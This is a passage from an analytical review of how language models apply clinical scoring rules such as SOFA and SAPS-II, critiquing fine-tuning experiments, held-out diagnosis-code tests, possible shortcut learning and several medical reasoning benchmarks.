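Most of this is hidden in the final verdicts. On sepsis, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.254 and the one-shot 8B model 0.231, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). Judged by their verdicts alone, the two models would have seemed about equally good, although one calculated the current SOFA score almost perfectly and the other almost never got it right.

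*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that checking each step exposes errors that are missed when only the final answer is checked. Wang and colleagues re-marked GPT-4o's answers on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of 55 medical calculators, and counted an answer as correct only if the formula, extracted values, arithmetic and final result were all correct. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Part of the drop may come from replacing the benchmark's 5% margin with a stricter tolerance for rounding. Wang and colleagues also relied on a language model to judge the steps, whereas Staniek and colleagues could compute the right answer to every step with a program.

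That kind of marking requires a fixed format. When Staniek and colleagues gave the same one-shot prompt to HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, it did not follow the template, so they could score only its verdicts. One of its answers described an increase from 4 to 6 as one point and gave the requirement for sepsis as two, but still diagnosed sepsis on the grounds that the doctors suspected an infection.

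### SAPS-II and a formula learned from examples

SAPS-II is the second version of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score. *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993) describes its development from the records of 13,152 patients in 137 intensive-care units. Like SOFA, it assigns points by thresholds, but it also converts the total S into a probability of dying in hospital:

logit = −7.7631 + 0.0737 · S + 0.9971 · ln(S + 1)

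probability = e^logit / (1 + e^logit)

Staniek and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old woman. She gets 15 points for her age, 5 for low blood pressure, 6 for her oxygen ratio and 11 for passing only 140 ml of urine, for a total of 37. This total gives a logit of −1.409 and a 19.6% probability of dying. The calculation uses only the first day, so the model does not need to forecast anything.

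On this conversion, the fine-tuned model scored about 1.0 for derivation correctness and about 0.99 for value correctness on both the logit and the probability. No one-shot model got more than 14% of the SAPS-II totals right. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning lets a model learn a non-linear calculation from examples, while prompting does not.

The results don't fully support either half of that conclusion. SAPS-II totals are whole numbers below 170, and the common ones must recur many times in the training data. A model that had memorised a table of totals and their probabilities would score about as well as one that calculated logarithms. A tester could distinguish the two by removing a range of totals from the training data and checking whether the model still converts those totals to probabilities correctly.

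The one-shot models' low scores on the total are also poor evidence of how well they apply the formula, because the total is calculated first. A model with the wrong total gets the wrong probability even if it converts that total correctly.

The prompt may have caused some of those wrong totals. The standard table reproduced in *Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II) and expanded version* gives 12 points for ages 60 to 69 and 15 for ages 70 to 74. The prompt, as printed, gives 15 and 16 for those ages, but its worked example gives a 70-year-old 15 points. The prompt also has no entry for ages 75 to 79. If the models received this version, following its rules would have given a 65-year-old with a true total of 37 a score of 40, outside the 5% margin.

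### Exceptions taken from the medical literature

The dialysis exception is one of seven that Staniek and colleagues wrote for patients whose chronic illness or treatment makes the SOFA thresholds misleading. The other six depend on diagnosis codes in the patient's record.

| Condition in the record | Score it sets |
|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease, stage 3 | Kidneys 2 |
| Chronic kidney disease, stage 4 | Kidneys 3 |
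| Chronic kidney disease, stage 5 | Kidneys 4 |
| Renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis | Kidneys 4 |
| Leukaemia or lymphoma | Clotting 4 |
| Moderate to severe liver disease | Liver 2 |
| Dementia | Brain 2 |

Exceptions can conflict with each other and with the measurements. A patient with stage 4 kidney disease who is on dialysis qualifies for both 3 and 4 kidney points. A patient with severe liver disease and a bilirubin of 13 would get 4 liver points from the thresholds, but the list, read literally, would lower that to 2. A model has to learn from the examples which score applies, and cases like these would test whether it has.

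When the training and test data included these exceptions, the fine-tuned model again got 97.9% of first-day totals right. Its value correctness was 0.998 for the brain, 0.999 for clotting, 1.000 for the liver and 0.998 for the kidneys. The best one-shot model, Qwen3.6-27B, got 40.7% of totals right.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model exceptions along with the ordinary rule. If the model had ignored leukaemia, lymphoma or dialysis, its organ scores would almost certainly be lower, unless such patients were very rare. But the averages do not measure its accuracy on the exceptional patients alone. A kidney score of 0.998 means about six errors in 3,000. If all six occurred among, say, 90 patients with a kidney exception, accuracy on those patients would be about 93%.

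All seven of these conditions appeared in training, so a model could succeed by memorising which codes go with which scores, without learning that the codes for leukaemia and lymphoma belong together. The researchers tested held-out codes only with a separate set of synthetic exceptions.

### One worked example against 15,000

The prompt never stated the exceptions, so the difference between 97.9% and 40.7% does not measure how much better fine-tuning works than stating the rule. The fine-tuned model also had 15,000 examples to learn from, compared with one for the one-shot models.

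That one example reveals very little. It describes a man on dialysis with advanced kidney disease and a lymphoma. His kidney score is 4, but the ordinary thresholds already give 4 because he passed no urine. The only visible exception is his clotting score, since a platelet count of 49 would normally earn 3 points but the example gives 4. A reader could easily take this for a mistake.

The model then has to score a patient with codes for leukaemia and portal hypertension, a complication of liver disease. A very capable model might extend lymphoma's effect on the clotting score to leukaemia, but nothing in the prompt implies that portal hypertension sets the liver score to 2. By the standard of Geiger and colleagues, scoring this patient is not a fair test of generalisation.

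Missing exceptions can't explain the whole difference, since the one-shot models also did badly on the ordinary SOFA task. The prompt for that task stated the thresholds but left out other things that the fine-tuned model could learn from its examples. The 70B model got 97% of platelet counts and creatinine values right, but only 22% of mean arterial pressures, 26% of urine totals and 28% of bilirubin values. Mean arterial pressures and urine totals require calculations that the prompt does not explain.

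The bilirubin errors may have to do with missing data. Several of the researchers' examples contain an oxygen pressure or ratio of exactly 770. An arterial oxygen pressure of 770 mmHg would exceed atmospheric pressure at sea level, so 770 is almost certainly a placeholder for a missing measurement. If missing bilirubin values also have a placeholder, it will have appeared thousands of times in a fine-tuned model's training data, while a one-shot model has to guess it. A wrong guess would not show whether the model can apply a threshold.

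In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added each calculator's formula or scoring table to the prompt. This raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, on MedCalc-Bench from 51.9% to 81.5% without fine-tuning, above the 74% of the best published system trained on the benchmark. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model, then solved 140 of the 198 remaining problems with a slightly better prompt. Krohn-Grimberghe estimated that it could reach 95% to 97% on the full benchmark, assuming it would also have solved the problems outside those 198. GPT-5.2-Thinking had search and other tools, and GLM-4.6V may have run some calculations in Python, so these results don't measure unaided rule-following.

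Small models benefit less from instructions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Staniek and colleagues fine-tuned, got 25% of rule-based scores right when given a worked example from the same calculator, while GPT-4o got 62%. Fine-tuning may therefore be the better way to get reliable scores from a model of that size. Finding out whether it is also better for a strong model would require a prompt that lists all seven exceptions and includes instructions for handling missing values.

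Restrictions on the data make that comparison harder. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) restates the rule against sending the records to third parties through online services and strongly recommends models that run locally. This is probably why every model in the comparison is open.

A hospital could also avoid the problem by having a program apply the rule instead of a language model. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) proposes that the model extract the values from the notes and a program do the calculation. Such a program would apply a written exception every time, provided the model had found the relevant diagnosis.

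### Is forecasting the bottleneck?

Staniek and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to predicting sepsis is forecasting a patient's measurements, not applying the rules to them. Their results for the two days support this.

| Fine-tuned model, value correctness | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | 0.997 | 0.364 |
| Creatinine | 0.998 | 0.395 |
| Urine output | 0.966 | 0.133 |
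| Clotting score | 0.999 | 0.839 |
| Kidney score | 0.997 | 0.553 |
| Total SOFA score | 0.979 | 0.203 |

The clotting score is right much more often than the platelet count because the forecast count only has to fall in the right range. If a patient's count will be 310, a forecast of 200 is far off but still gives the correct score of 0. The total is right less often than any single organ score because all six scores normally have to be correct.

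Nearly all of the fine-tuned model's loss of accuracy on the second day comes from its forecasts rather than from worse rule application. In forced derivation, where the researchers supplied the real second-day measurements, the model gave the right score for each organ at least 99.6% of the time. If its errors were independent, all six scores would be right for about 99% of patients. When the model had to use its own forecasts, the total was right for only 20%. The thresholds and the arithmetic are the same in both cases.

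A better forecaster should then improve the result, and it did, slightly. The researchers trained a separate network to predict the clinical variables hour by hour. Inserting its predictions into the prompt as text raised the share of correct second-day totals from 20.3% to 22.0%. When they instead converted its output into a form the language model could process directly and trained the two together, the share rose to 24.3%. Derivation correctness for the total stayed close to 1.000.

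The text-only model got 24.4% of second-day totals right when the data included the seven exceptions, compared with 20.3% without them. A likely reason is that an exception fixes an organ's score regardless of the measurements, so the model has less to forecast.

The researchers also trained models to predict sepsis directly from the first day's data, without SOFA scores or written steps. One used the same architecture as the combined model but gave only a yes-or-no answer. The others used XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

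| Method | Sepsis F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, text only | 0.254 |
| Fine-tuned model, forecasts inserted as text | 0.272 |
| Fine-tuned model, trained together with the forecaster | 0.309 |
| Direct prediction, same architecture | 0.277 |
| Direct prediction, XGBoost | 0.300 |
| Direct prediction, XGBoost with summaries of changes over time | 0.332 |

Methods that skip the written rules don't do much better than the language model, which suggests that the rules aren't holding it back. The comparison can't show that the first day's data contain too little information for a better prediction, because all of these methods could be missing the same signal. The test set also contains only about 220 septic patients, so the exact order of the methods means little. All of them perform poorly for practical purposes. The text-only model found 26% of the septic patients, and about three quarters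 of its alarms were false.

SAPS-II provides a check on the explanation. For SAPS-II, the same kind of model applies thresholds and a more complicated formula but does not have to predict future values, and its final probabilities are about 99% correct.

The evidence that forecasting is the bottleneck is therefore strong for these patients and these rules. The forecasting results cannot support Staniek and colleagues' further claim that out-of-distribution generalisation is not the bottleneck, because the researchers changed only the source of the measurements, from the model's forecasts to the real values. They kept the thresholds, the template and the mix of patients the same as in the training data. A model that had memorised the wording of the template, or the list of codes for each exception, could show the same fall from the first day to the second.

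## The gap between seen and unseen exception codes in the SOFA experiment

In a separate experiment, Staniek and colleagues invented exceptions to the SOFA score that depend on diagnosis codes, and tested the model on some codes it had not seen in fine-tuning. The model scored perfectly with and without the new codes, so the measured generalisation gap was zero. This rules out a memorised list of codes, provided that the marking would have caught a missed exception. The model may still have relied only on the first letter of each code.

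### Sixteen codes assigned at random

The researchers used invented exceptions because doctors have not agreed on how the SOFA score should treat existing illnesses. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, they suggested leaving the kidney score out of the total for patients with chronic kidney disease, and they built a dataset around that idea. They gave each patient's record either the ICD-10 code of one existing illness or no code. They chose among these options at random, with equal chances for each, regardless of the patient's real diagnoses, so a man with healthy kidneys could have a code for kidney failure.

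The codes cover every organ system in the score except the brain. Eleven appeared in fine-tuning, and five appeared only in the test.

| Organ system | Codes used in fine-tuning | Code used only in the test | Test patients with that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | J40, J41, J42 (forms of bronchitis) | J44.9 (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) | 166 |
| Kidneys | N18.9 (chronic kidney disease), N28 (other kidney disorders) | N19 (unspecified kidney failure) | 204 |
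| Clotting | D68.4 (acquired clotting-factor deficiency), D68.5 (primary thrombophilia) | D68.6 (other thrombophilia) | 176 |
| Liver | K70.0 (alcoholic fatty liver), K70.41 (alcoholic liver failure with coma) | K70.3 (alcoholic cirrhosis) | 162 |
| Circulation | I50.0 (congestive heart failure), I50.9 (unspecified heart failure) | I50.1 (left ventricular failure) | 193 |

The ID test has 3,000 patients, each with one of the eleven familiar codes or none. The OOD test has 3,001 patients, of whom 901 have a held-out code, 1,911 have a familiar one and 189 have none. If the fine-tuning set had the usual 15,000 records, each familiar code appeared about 1,250 times, but there were only two or three different codes for each organ.

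The next table gives the results. "Totals changed" is the share of patients whose code makes their SOFA total differ from the ordinary one.

| SOFA total | Totals changed, ID | Totals changed, OOD | Derivation correctness, ID | Derivation correctness, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 40.4% | 42.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second day (forecast) | 43.3% | 45.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

### The case for a learned exception

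Staniek and colleagues conclude that the model learned the pattern of the exception, not just the particular codes in its training data, and several aspects of the design support this.

A model that had memorised the eleven familiar codes would have no entry for N19, so it would presumably apply the ordinary rule and get the total wrong whenever the exception changes it. In the OOD test, 93.7% of patients have a code and 42.4% have a changed first-day total, so a code changes the total for about 45% of the patients who have one. A model relying on a memorised list would therefore fail on roughly 410 of the 901 patients with held-out codes and score about 0.86 overall, whereas the tested model scored 1.000.

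A model might also have learned that any code triggers some exception, but not which organ a new code refers to. If it picked one of the five organs at random for each new code, its chance of getting all five codes right would be 1 in 3,125.

Random assignment of the codes also rules out the possibility that a model infers the exceptions from the measurements. In real records, patients with a code for kidney disease tend to have high creatinine, so a model could adjust the kidney score from the creatinine alone. Here the codes are unrelated to the measurements, so a model has to use the code to know that an exception applies. Random assignment also means that, apart from their codes, the patients in the two tests differ only by chance.

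The researchers invented the exception, so the model must have learned from the fine-tuning examples that a code changes an organ's contribution to the total. It also had to score the other five organs as usual. The small networks that Du and colleagues studied learned a separate override for each planted error, whereas this model seems to have extended a single override to codes that were not in its fine-tuning examples.

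Staniek and colleagues limit their conclusion to a covariate shift within a scheme they constructed. The codes are new, but the disease classes, the exception, the wording of the record and the hospital are the same as in training. So the result doesn't cover new classes of disease or new kinds of exception.

### Was the organ's score dropped or raised?

The two versions of the study describe the exception differently. In the first, a code excludes the affected organ's score from the total. In the November 2026 revision, it raises that score to the maximum of 4. The results are identical in both versions, including the percentages of changed totals.

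Those percentages help to show which description is right. If the exception drops the organ's score, the total changes only when that score was above 0. If it raises the score to 4, the total changes only when the score was below 4. In the ID test, 2,726 of the 3,000 patients (90.9%) have a code, so the share of these patients whose first-day total changed is

0.404 / 0.909 = 0.44

Under the first description, 44% of the affected organ scores were above 0 before the exception, which is plausible. Under the revised description, only 44% were below 4, so 56% must already have been at the maximum of 4. The five organs would then average at least 0.56 · 4 = 2.2 points each, or about 11 points together. Even without the brain score, that is nearly twice the mean total of 5.64 that Ono and colleagues found for Japanese admissions.

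Data on individual organs also contradict the revised description. The liver score was 0 in about 88% of Ranzani and colleagues' admissions. *Sex differences in the SOFA score of ICU patients with sepsis* reports that low scores are by far the most common for clotting, the liver and the brain, and that only the circulation score tends to be high. The patients in that study all had sepsis or septic shock, so they were probably sicker than Staniek and colleagues' patients, only 7% of whom became septic the next day. Staniek and colleagues also scored an organ as 0 when its measurements were missing, which makes low scores even more common.

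On the first day, the 75-year-old man from the earlier examples has 1 point for circulation, 2 for the lungs and 0 for clotting, liver and kidneys. Dropping a score changes his total if his code concerns the lungs or the circulation, as five of the eleven familiar codes do. Raising a score to 4 would change his total with any of the eleven.

Judging from the numbers, the experiment behind the percentages almost certainly dropped the organ's score. The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that the revision misdescribes the old experiment, perhaps because the clinical exceptions added in the same revision do set organ scores to fixed values. The researchers may instead have repeated the experiment with the new rule and kept the old percentages. They name a public code repository, and the script that generated the data would show which explanation is correct.

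For the diagnosis of sepsis, it makes no difference which description is right. The code applies on both days, so the organ contributes the same amount to both totals, and that amount cancels out. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the other five scores on the two days, then

(R₂ + 4) − (R₁ + 4) = (R₂ + 0) − (R₁ + 0) = R₂ − R₁

If the man has the code N19, his totals are 5 and 5 when the kidney score is dropped and 9 and 9 when it is raised. His ordinary totals, 5 and 9, meet the criterion for sepsis, but neither of the other pairs does. Checking the verdicts would therefore not reveal which exception the model had learned.

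### Would the total reveal a missed exception?

The perfect scores are for derivation correctness, which measures whether a conclusion follows from what the model itself wrote. Whether that measure would detect a missed exception depends on where the exception appears in the chain.

A patient with the code N19 might have a kidney score of 3 by the ordinary thresholds and other scores that add up to 5. A model that overlooks the code writes a kidney score of 3 and a total of 8. The table compares these scores with the correct answer under three ways of writing the exception.

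| How the chain expresses the exception | Correct kidney score and total | Does the wrong total of 8 follow from the written organ scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney score set to 0 | 0 and 5 | yes |
| Kidney score left at 3 but omitted from the total | 3 and 5 | no, because the code excludes the kidneys |
| Kidney score set to 4 | 4 and 9 | yes |

In the first and third rows, the model makes its mistake in the kidney score and then adds correctly, so a program that checks only the addition would mark the total as right. The fine-tuned model also scored 1.000 for derivation correctness on its totals in the ordinary SOFA task, which had no exceptions to learn. If the data were written in one of these two ways, the same score in the exception experiment may show only that the model can add.

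In the second row, the total can be wrong even though the kidney score is right, and the test works as intended. This requires the marking program to account for the exceptions. If it always added all six scores, it would reject the correct total for about 40% of patients, and the model could not have scored 1.000.

The available descriptions differ. In the first version, the organ's score is disregarded "in the calculation of total SOFA", which fits the second row. In the revision's clinical exceptions, such as the one for lymphoma, the organ score itself changes. If the researchers wrote the synthetic exceptions the same way, the derivation score for the total would not reveal a missed exception.

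Value correctness would avoid the problem, because it compares the model's total with the true one. The model did well on the clinical exceptions by that measure, so it probably didn't fail on the eleven familiar codes here. Its performance on the five held-out codes is less certain, because no other result in the study covers them.

If the marking worked, the model's perfect score is evidence about each code individually. Leaving out a liver score changes the total only when that score is above 0, so if 88% of livers score 0, missing the exception for K70.3 would produce errors for only about 19 of the 162 patients with that code. But 19 errors among 3,001 patients would still have lowered the model's overall score to 0.994. The model therefore can't have ignored any of the five codes completely, unless hardly any patients with that code had points for the affected organ.

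### The first letter identifies the organ

Even on the assumption that the marking was sound, the test leaves open how the model recognised the new codes. Every lung code begins with J, every kidney code with N, every clotting code with D, every liver code with K and every circulation code with I. A short program could therefore handle all sixteen codes:

J → lungs, N → kidneys, D → clotting, K → liver, I → circulation

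This program would score 1.000 on both tests. For every patient's code in both tests, the first letter gives the same answer as the disease class, so a larger sample of the same kind could not distinguish the two. The program also suits the training data well because it needs only five entries, while a full list needs eleven.

A model would also make no mistakes if it treated each new code like the familiar code with the most similar spelling. D68.6, I50.1 and K70.3 each share their first three characters with a familiar code, while J44.9 and N19 share their first two. Llama 3.1 processes text in short pieces, and it probably splits N19 into the letter N and the number 19. In that case, the letter N, which identifies the organ, is not new to the model.

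The letter is a meaningful cue because ICD-10 assigns letters to broad groups of disease. J covers diseases of the respiratory system, K the digestive system, N the urinary and genital organs, and I the circulatory system, while D is divided between blood disorders and certain tumours. But it is also misleading, because these groups are much broader than the classes in the experiment. Appendicitis has a K code and an enlarged prostate has an N code, but neither is a reason to disregard a liver or kidney score.

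In a hospital, this mistake could hide sepsis. Pneumonia, one of the most common causes of sepsis, has the code J18.9. Suppose a patient with pneumonia has a lung score of 0 on the first day and 3 on the second, and no other score changes. The total rises by 3 points, which meets the criterion for sepsis. A model that drops the lung score for every J code would find no rise and report no sepsis. The exception is meant for long-standing illness and shouldn't apply to pneumonia, which is the new illness the score is supposed to detect.

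The clinical exceptions in the revision do include codes whose opening characters are misleading. They use ICD-9, the previous version of the coding system, in which codes 390 to 459 cover the circulatory system. But codes 403 and 404, for kidney disease caused by high blood pressure, affect the kidney score, and code 456, which includes swollen veins caused by liver disease, affects the liver score. The model's high accuracy on the clinical exceptions suggests that it can learn such codes, though perhaps only by memorising them, since all of them appeared in training.

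The experiment held out only five codes, which further limits its conclusions. Even with a random sample, five passes out of five would give a lower bound of only about 55% on the pass rate for similar codes. The researchers instead picked one close relative of the training codes for each organ.

### What the model may already know about the codes

Llama 3.1's pretraining data very probably included all five held-out codes, often next to the disease names. The model may therefore associate N19 with kidney failure, link it to the kidney codes from fine-tuning and apply the same exception.

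This would be a much better result than reliance on the first letter, because the model would have learned a rule about kidney disease and applied it to a case it recognised as kidney disease, much as a doctor would. Staniek and colleagues' conclusion would be correct, but its success would depend on the codes being well known. The model might fail on a hospital's private codes or on codes introduced after its pretraining.

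The two explanations predict different results for I12, the ICD-10 code for kidney disease caused by high blood pressure. A model that uses the code's meaning should drop the kidney score, whereas one that uses its first letter should drop the circulation score. Both models should give the same answer for N19.

One could also prompt the original model, before fine-tuning, to name the organ each code concerns. If it can't do so for N19 but the fine-tuned model scores N19 correctly, the fine-tuned model is probably relying on the code's spelling rather than on information about the disease. If the original model can name the organ, both explanations remain possible, because the fine-tuned model may not use that information when scoring.

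### A sharper test

A better test would include codes whose first letter does not match their disease class. The table gives examples. In the lower four rows, the correct response is to apply the ordinary SOFA rules.

| Code | Diagnosis | Score to drop, by disease class | Score to drop, by first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| I12 | Kidney disease caused by high blood pressure | kidneys | circulation |
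| D86.0 | Sarcoidosis of the lungs | lungs | clotting |
| B18 | Chronic viral hepatitis | liver | none |
| K35 | Acute appendicitis | none | liver |
| J18.9 | Pneumonia | none | lungs |
| N40 | Enlarged prostate | none | kidneys |
| D50 | Iron-deficiency anaemia | none | clotting |

The upper rows are necessary because a model that had only memorised the familiar codes would apply the ordinary rules to every new code, and so would get all of the lower rows right. Some real codes, such as I13, which covers disease of both the heart and the kidneys, don't have a clear answer. The experimenters should leave such codes out and decide which organ each remaining code affects before running the test.

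The patients also need to be chosen carefully, because dropping a score of 0 doesn't change the total. The man from the earlier examples would be a good test of I12 on his second day, when he has 4 points for the kidneys, 1 for circulation and an ordinary total of 9. Given those measurements, a model should reach a total of 5 if it drops the kidney score, 8 if it goes by the code's first letter and drops the circulation score, and 9 if it ignores the code. He can't be used to test K35, because his liver score is 0 and the total would be 9 whether or not the model dropped it.

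Staniek and colleagues could run this part on their existing model, without further training, to find out which of the possible rules it had learned. A failure would not show that the model is unable to learn the right one, because every code in its training data triggered an exception. Dropping the liver score for appendicitis is consistent with those examples, so the test would be unfair by Geiger and colleagues' standard.

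A fair test would require adding codes to the training data and fine-tuning the model again. Some of the added codes should share a letter with an exception without triggering one, such as K21 for acid reflux and N41 for prostatitis. Others should trigger a familiar exception under a different letter, such as E11.2 for diabetes with kidney complications. The model could then no longer get the training answers right from the first letter alone. If it still dropped the circulation score for I12, and the original model could identify I12 as a kidney disease, that would be good evidence of a failure to generalise.

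Invented codes would separate the rule from what the model learned about ICD-10 in pretraining. One record could contain "QX3, a chronic disease of the kidneys", and an otherwise identical record could contain "QX3, a chronic disease of the skin". Only the first should lose its kidney score. The code doesn't indicate the organ, so the model has to use the definition. Training should include other invented codes with definitions, or a model might fail only because the format is unfamiliar. A harder version would give a kidney disease an invented code beginning with K, the letter ICD-10 uses for liver diseases.

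The results should include a score for each code, based on comparing the model's values for the affected organ's score and the total with the true values. The organ score shows whether the model applied the exception, and the total shows whether it carried the change through. Totals alone are not enough, even with well-chosen patients. The model might drop the score of any of five organs, but only four scores above 0 are possible, so in any patient at least two of the model's possible answers give the same total.

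Such a test need not be larger than the existing one. The OOD test used 162 to 204 patients for each held-out code, but a few dozen would be enough to notice a misclassified code. A test of 60 codes with 50 patients each would use 3,000 records. If the researchers drew the codes at random from all ICD-10 codes for chronic diseases of the five organs, and the model passed every one, they could say with 95% confidence that it handles at least 95% of such codes. Codes that should not trigger an exception would need their own random sample.

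## Other clinical tests that change the question or the rule

Staniek and colleagues could hold out diagnosis codes because they controlled the fine-tuning data. Researchers who test a commercial model through prompts usually don't know what its developers trained it on, so they can't say which questions are in-distribution. Many of them instead take questions that models answer well, alter them in a way that should not trouble anyone who understands the medicine, and measure

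drop = score on the original questions − score on the altered questions

This resembles the generalisation gap, but the altered questions may be no further from the training data than the originals. A drop can mean that the model had memorised the originals or relied on a shortcut. It can also mean that the altered questions are harder or ambiguous, or that the answer key is wrong.

The unaltered questions are a weak test of strong models, which answer nearly all of them correctly. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing examination.

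### Taking away the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option (in one question, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. They asked six models to reason step by step through both versions of each.

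| Model | Original questions correct | Altered questions correct | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points. (The article's text and table differ on which of the three lost how much.) DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the least.

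Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. But to choose "None of the other answers" in the altered version, a model must also be confident enough to reject every treatment or diagnosis on the list. In the ordinary version, it can choose the best option even if it is unsure. Many exam questions ask for the best next step, and a second-best step may still seem acceptable. The researchers had to leave out 32 of their 100 questions, which suggests that the substitution often fails to produce a clear question.

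Models may also have learned from other exams that "none of the above" is seldom correct, which would be a shortcut based on how people write exams, not on medicine. A simple control would be to replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers". If accuracy fell there too, the phrase itself would be part of the problem. Having doctors take both versions would show how much harder the altered one is, but the study had no human participants.

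More recent models also depend on the answer options to some extent. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, removed the options from 71 questions about guidelines and tested the same knowledge with free answers. Accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points (5 questions) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.7 points (9 questions) for GPT-4.1 and 15.5 points (11 questions) for GPT-5.1.

Some drop is inevitable here, because a model can no longer guess. If it knows a share k of the answers and picks at random from m options otherwise, its multiple-choice score is

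k + (1 − k)/m

With k = 0.8 and four options, the score is 0.85, so removing the options lowers it by 5 points even though k stays the same. If the loss of blind guesses alone explained the 15.5-point drop, GPT-5.1 could have answered only 38% of the questions without guessing. It more likely used the options to recall answers or rule out implausible ones, which it can't do when a doctor asks an open question.

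### Shuffled, reworded and unanswerable questions

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, altered exam questions in three ways. They shuffled the options, rephrased the task so that the model had to identify true or false answers, and removed the correct answer. They also varied how much help the options gave, such as by adding more options or hiding the list. They tested eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, which Staniek and colleagues fine-tuned, to OpenAI's o1.

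The researchers used only questions that the models had answered correctly in their original form. They drew 100 questions that all five large models had got right, and a separate sample for the three small ones. They measured consistency, meaning how often a model still gave the right answer after the change.

Shuffling the answer options had little effect on the large models but a large effect on the small ones. A model that has memorised B as the answer will fail when the correct option moves to D. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models were repeating memorised answers. The small models did better on the rephrased questions than on the shuffled ones, which suggests that they knew much of the medicine but did not use it when they had a memorised answer.

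All the models had trouble when no correct answer was left, and consistency fell substantially even with an explicit "None of the above" option. When the prompt merely said that the model could answer this way, most models were consistent on fewer than 40% of questions. The models that had not been trained to reason did worst, but reasoning sometimes lowered consistency on the rephrased and unanswerable questions when the researchers hid the list of options.

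The test used only questions that every model had answered correctly. Wen and colleagues point out that such questions tend to be easy, so consistency on a full exam could be worse. But this selection also exaggerates the drop, because it sets the starting score to 100%. If a model gets each question right 90% of the time, and a tester repeats only the questions it has just answered correctly, the model will get about 90% of them right, an apparent drop of 10 points even though the questions haven't changed. The researchers took the majority of five answers to each question, which makes lucky successes rarer but does not eliminate them. Asking the unaltered questions a second time would measure this effect, which is unlikely to explain a fall below 40%.

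### Facts that models know but don't use

A model can fail a clinical question because it lacks a fact or because it doesn't apply a fact it has. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to separate these two causes by pairing each problem with a test of the knowledge it required. In each problem, the model reads a premise set in a clinical trial and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.

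In one of their examples, a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severely impaired kidneys takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. According to the statement, this will improve control of her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. Metformin is a common treatment for diabetes, but the rule has an exception because the drug is unsafe for patients with kidney function as poor as hers. The paired test is whether the dose is contraindicated because of her kidneys. A control version states the opposite.

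The researchers wrote ten problems for each of four kinds of inference and ran each problem ten times on six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models averaged 0.918 on the knowledge tests and 0.25 on the problems. On problems like the metformin one, where the answer depends on a combination of drug, dose and patient, they averaged 0.04. Their answers to the same problem agreed 87% of the time, so the errors were systematic. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it reliably.

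The two averages are hard to compare because random guessing would score 0.5 on the true-or-false knowledge tests but 0.33 on problems with three possible answers. The knowledge test also mentions the kidneys and the danger, so the model only has to confirm a reason it has been given. In the problem, it has to notice for itself that the woman's kidney function matters. A model could therefore fail to look for an exception that it would recognise if asked.

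A more serious problem is that the answer key conflicts with the paper's own definition of a contradiction. Jullien and colleagues define a contradiction as a pair of sentences that cannot both be true. One of their templates reports how patients fared after taking a drug, without a comparison group, and adds the statement that the treatment was effective. The key labels this a contradiction. But results without a comparison group leave open whether the drug works, so the correct label under their definition is "neutral". A model that gives this answer could lose every point on such problems.

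The metformin problem is debatable for a similar reason, since a dangerous drug may still lower blood sugar. The models scored below chance with highly consistent answers, a pattern that either systematic disagreement with the answer key or a systematic shortcut would produce. A count of how often the models answered "neutral" would help distinguish the two. As it stands, the benchmark is better evidence that models fail to mention relevant exceptions unprompted than that they are unable to reason with them.

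### Familiar cues that mislead

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC, a set of 100 new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. The questions are designed to provoke the Einstellung effect, a psychology term for sticking with a habitual method when it no longer fits.

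In one question, a patient who takes anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, has become less alert. Doctors would normally suspect bleeding in the brain and order a scan. But this patient has anencephaly, and in the question that means the brain is completely absent. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, set out the logic:

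- anticoagulants, by default → suspect a brain bleed
- brain bleed → the patient has a brain
- anencephaly → the patient has no brain

The last two rules together exclude a bleed, so they override the default, and the correct choice is to gather more information. A model that orders the scan has applied the default rule to a patient who is an exception to it.

Other questions give a laboratory value just beyond a familiar cutoff, along with a reason why that cutoff does not apply to the patient. These resemble the dialysis exception to the SOFA thresholds, but the test-taker has to work out the exception from general medical knowledge. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

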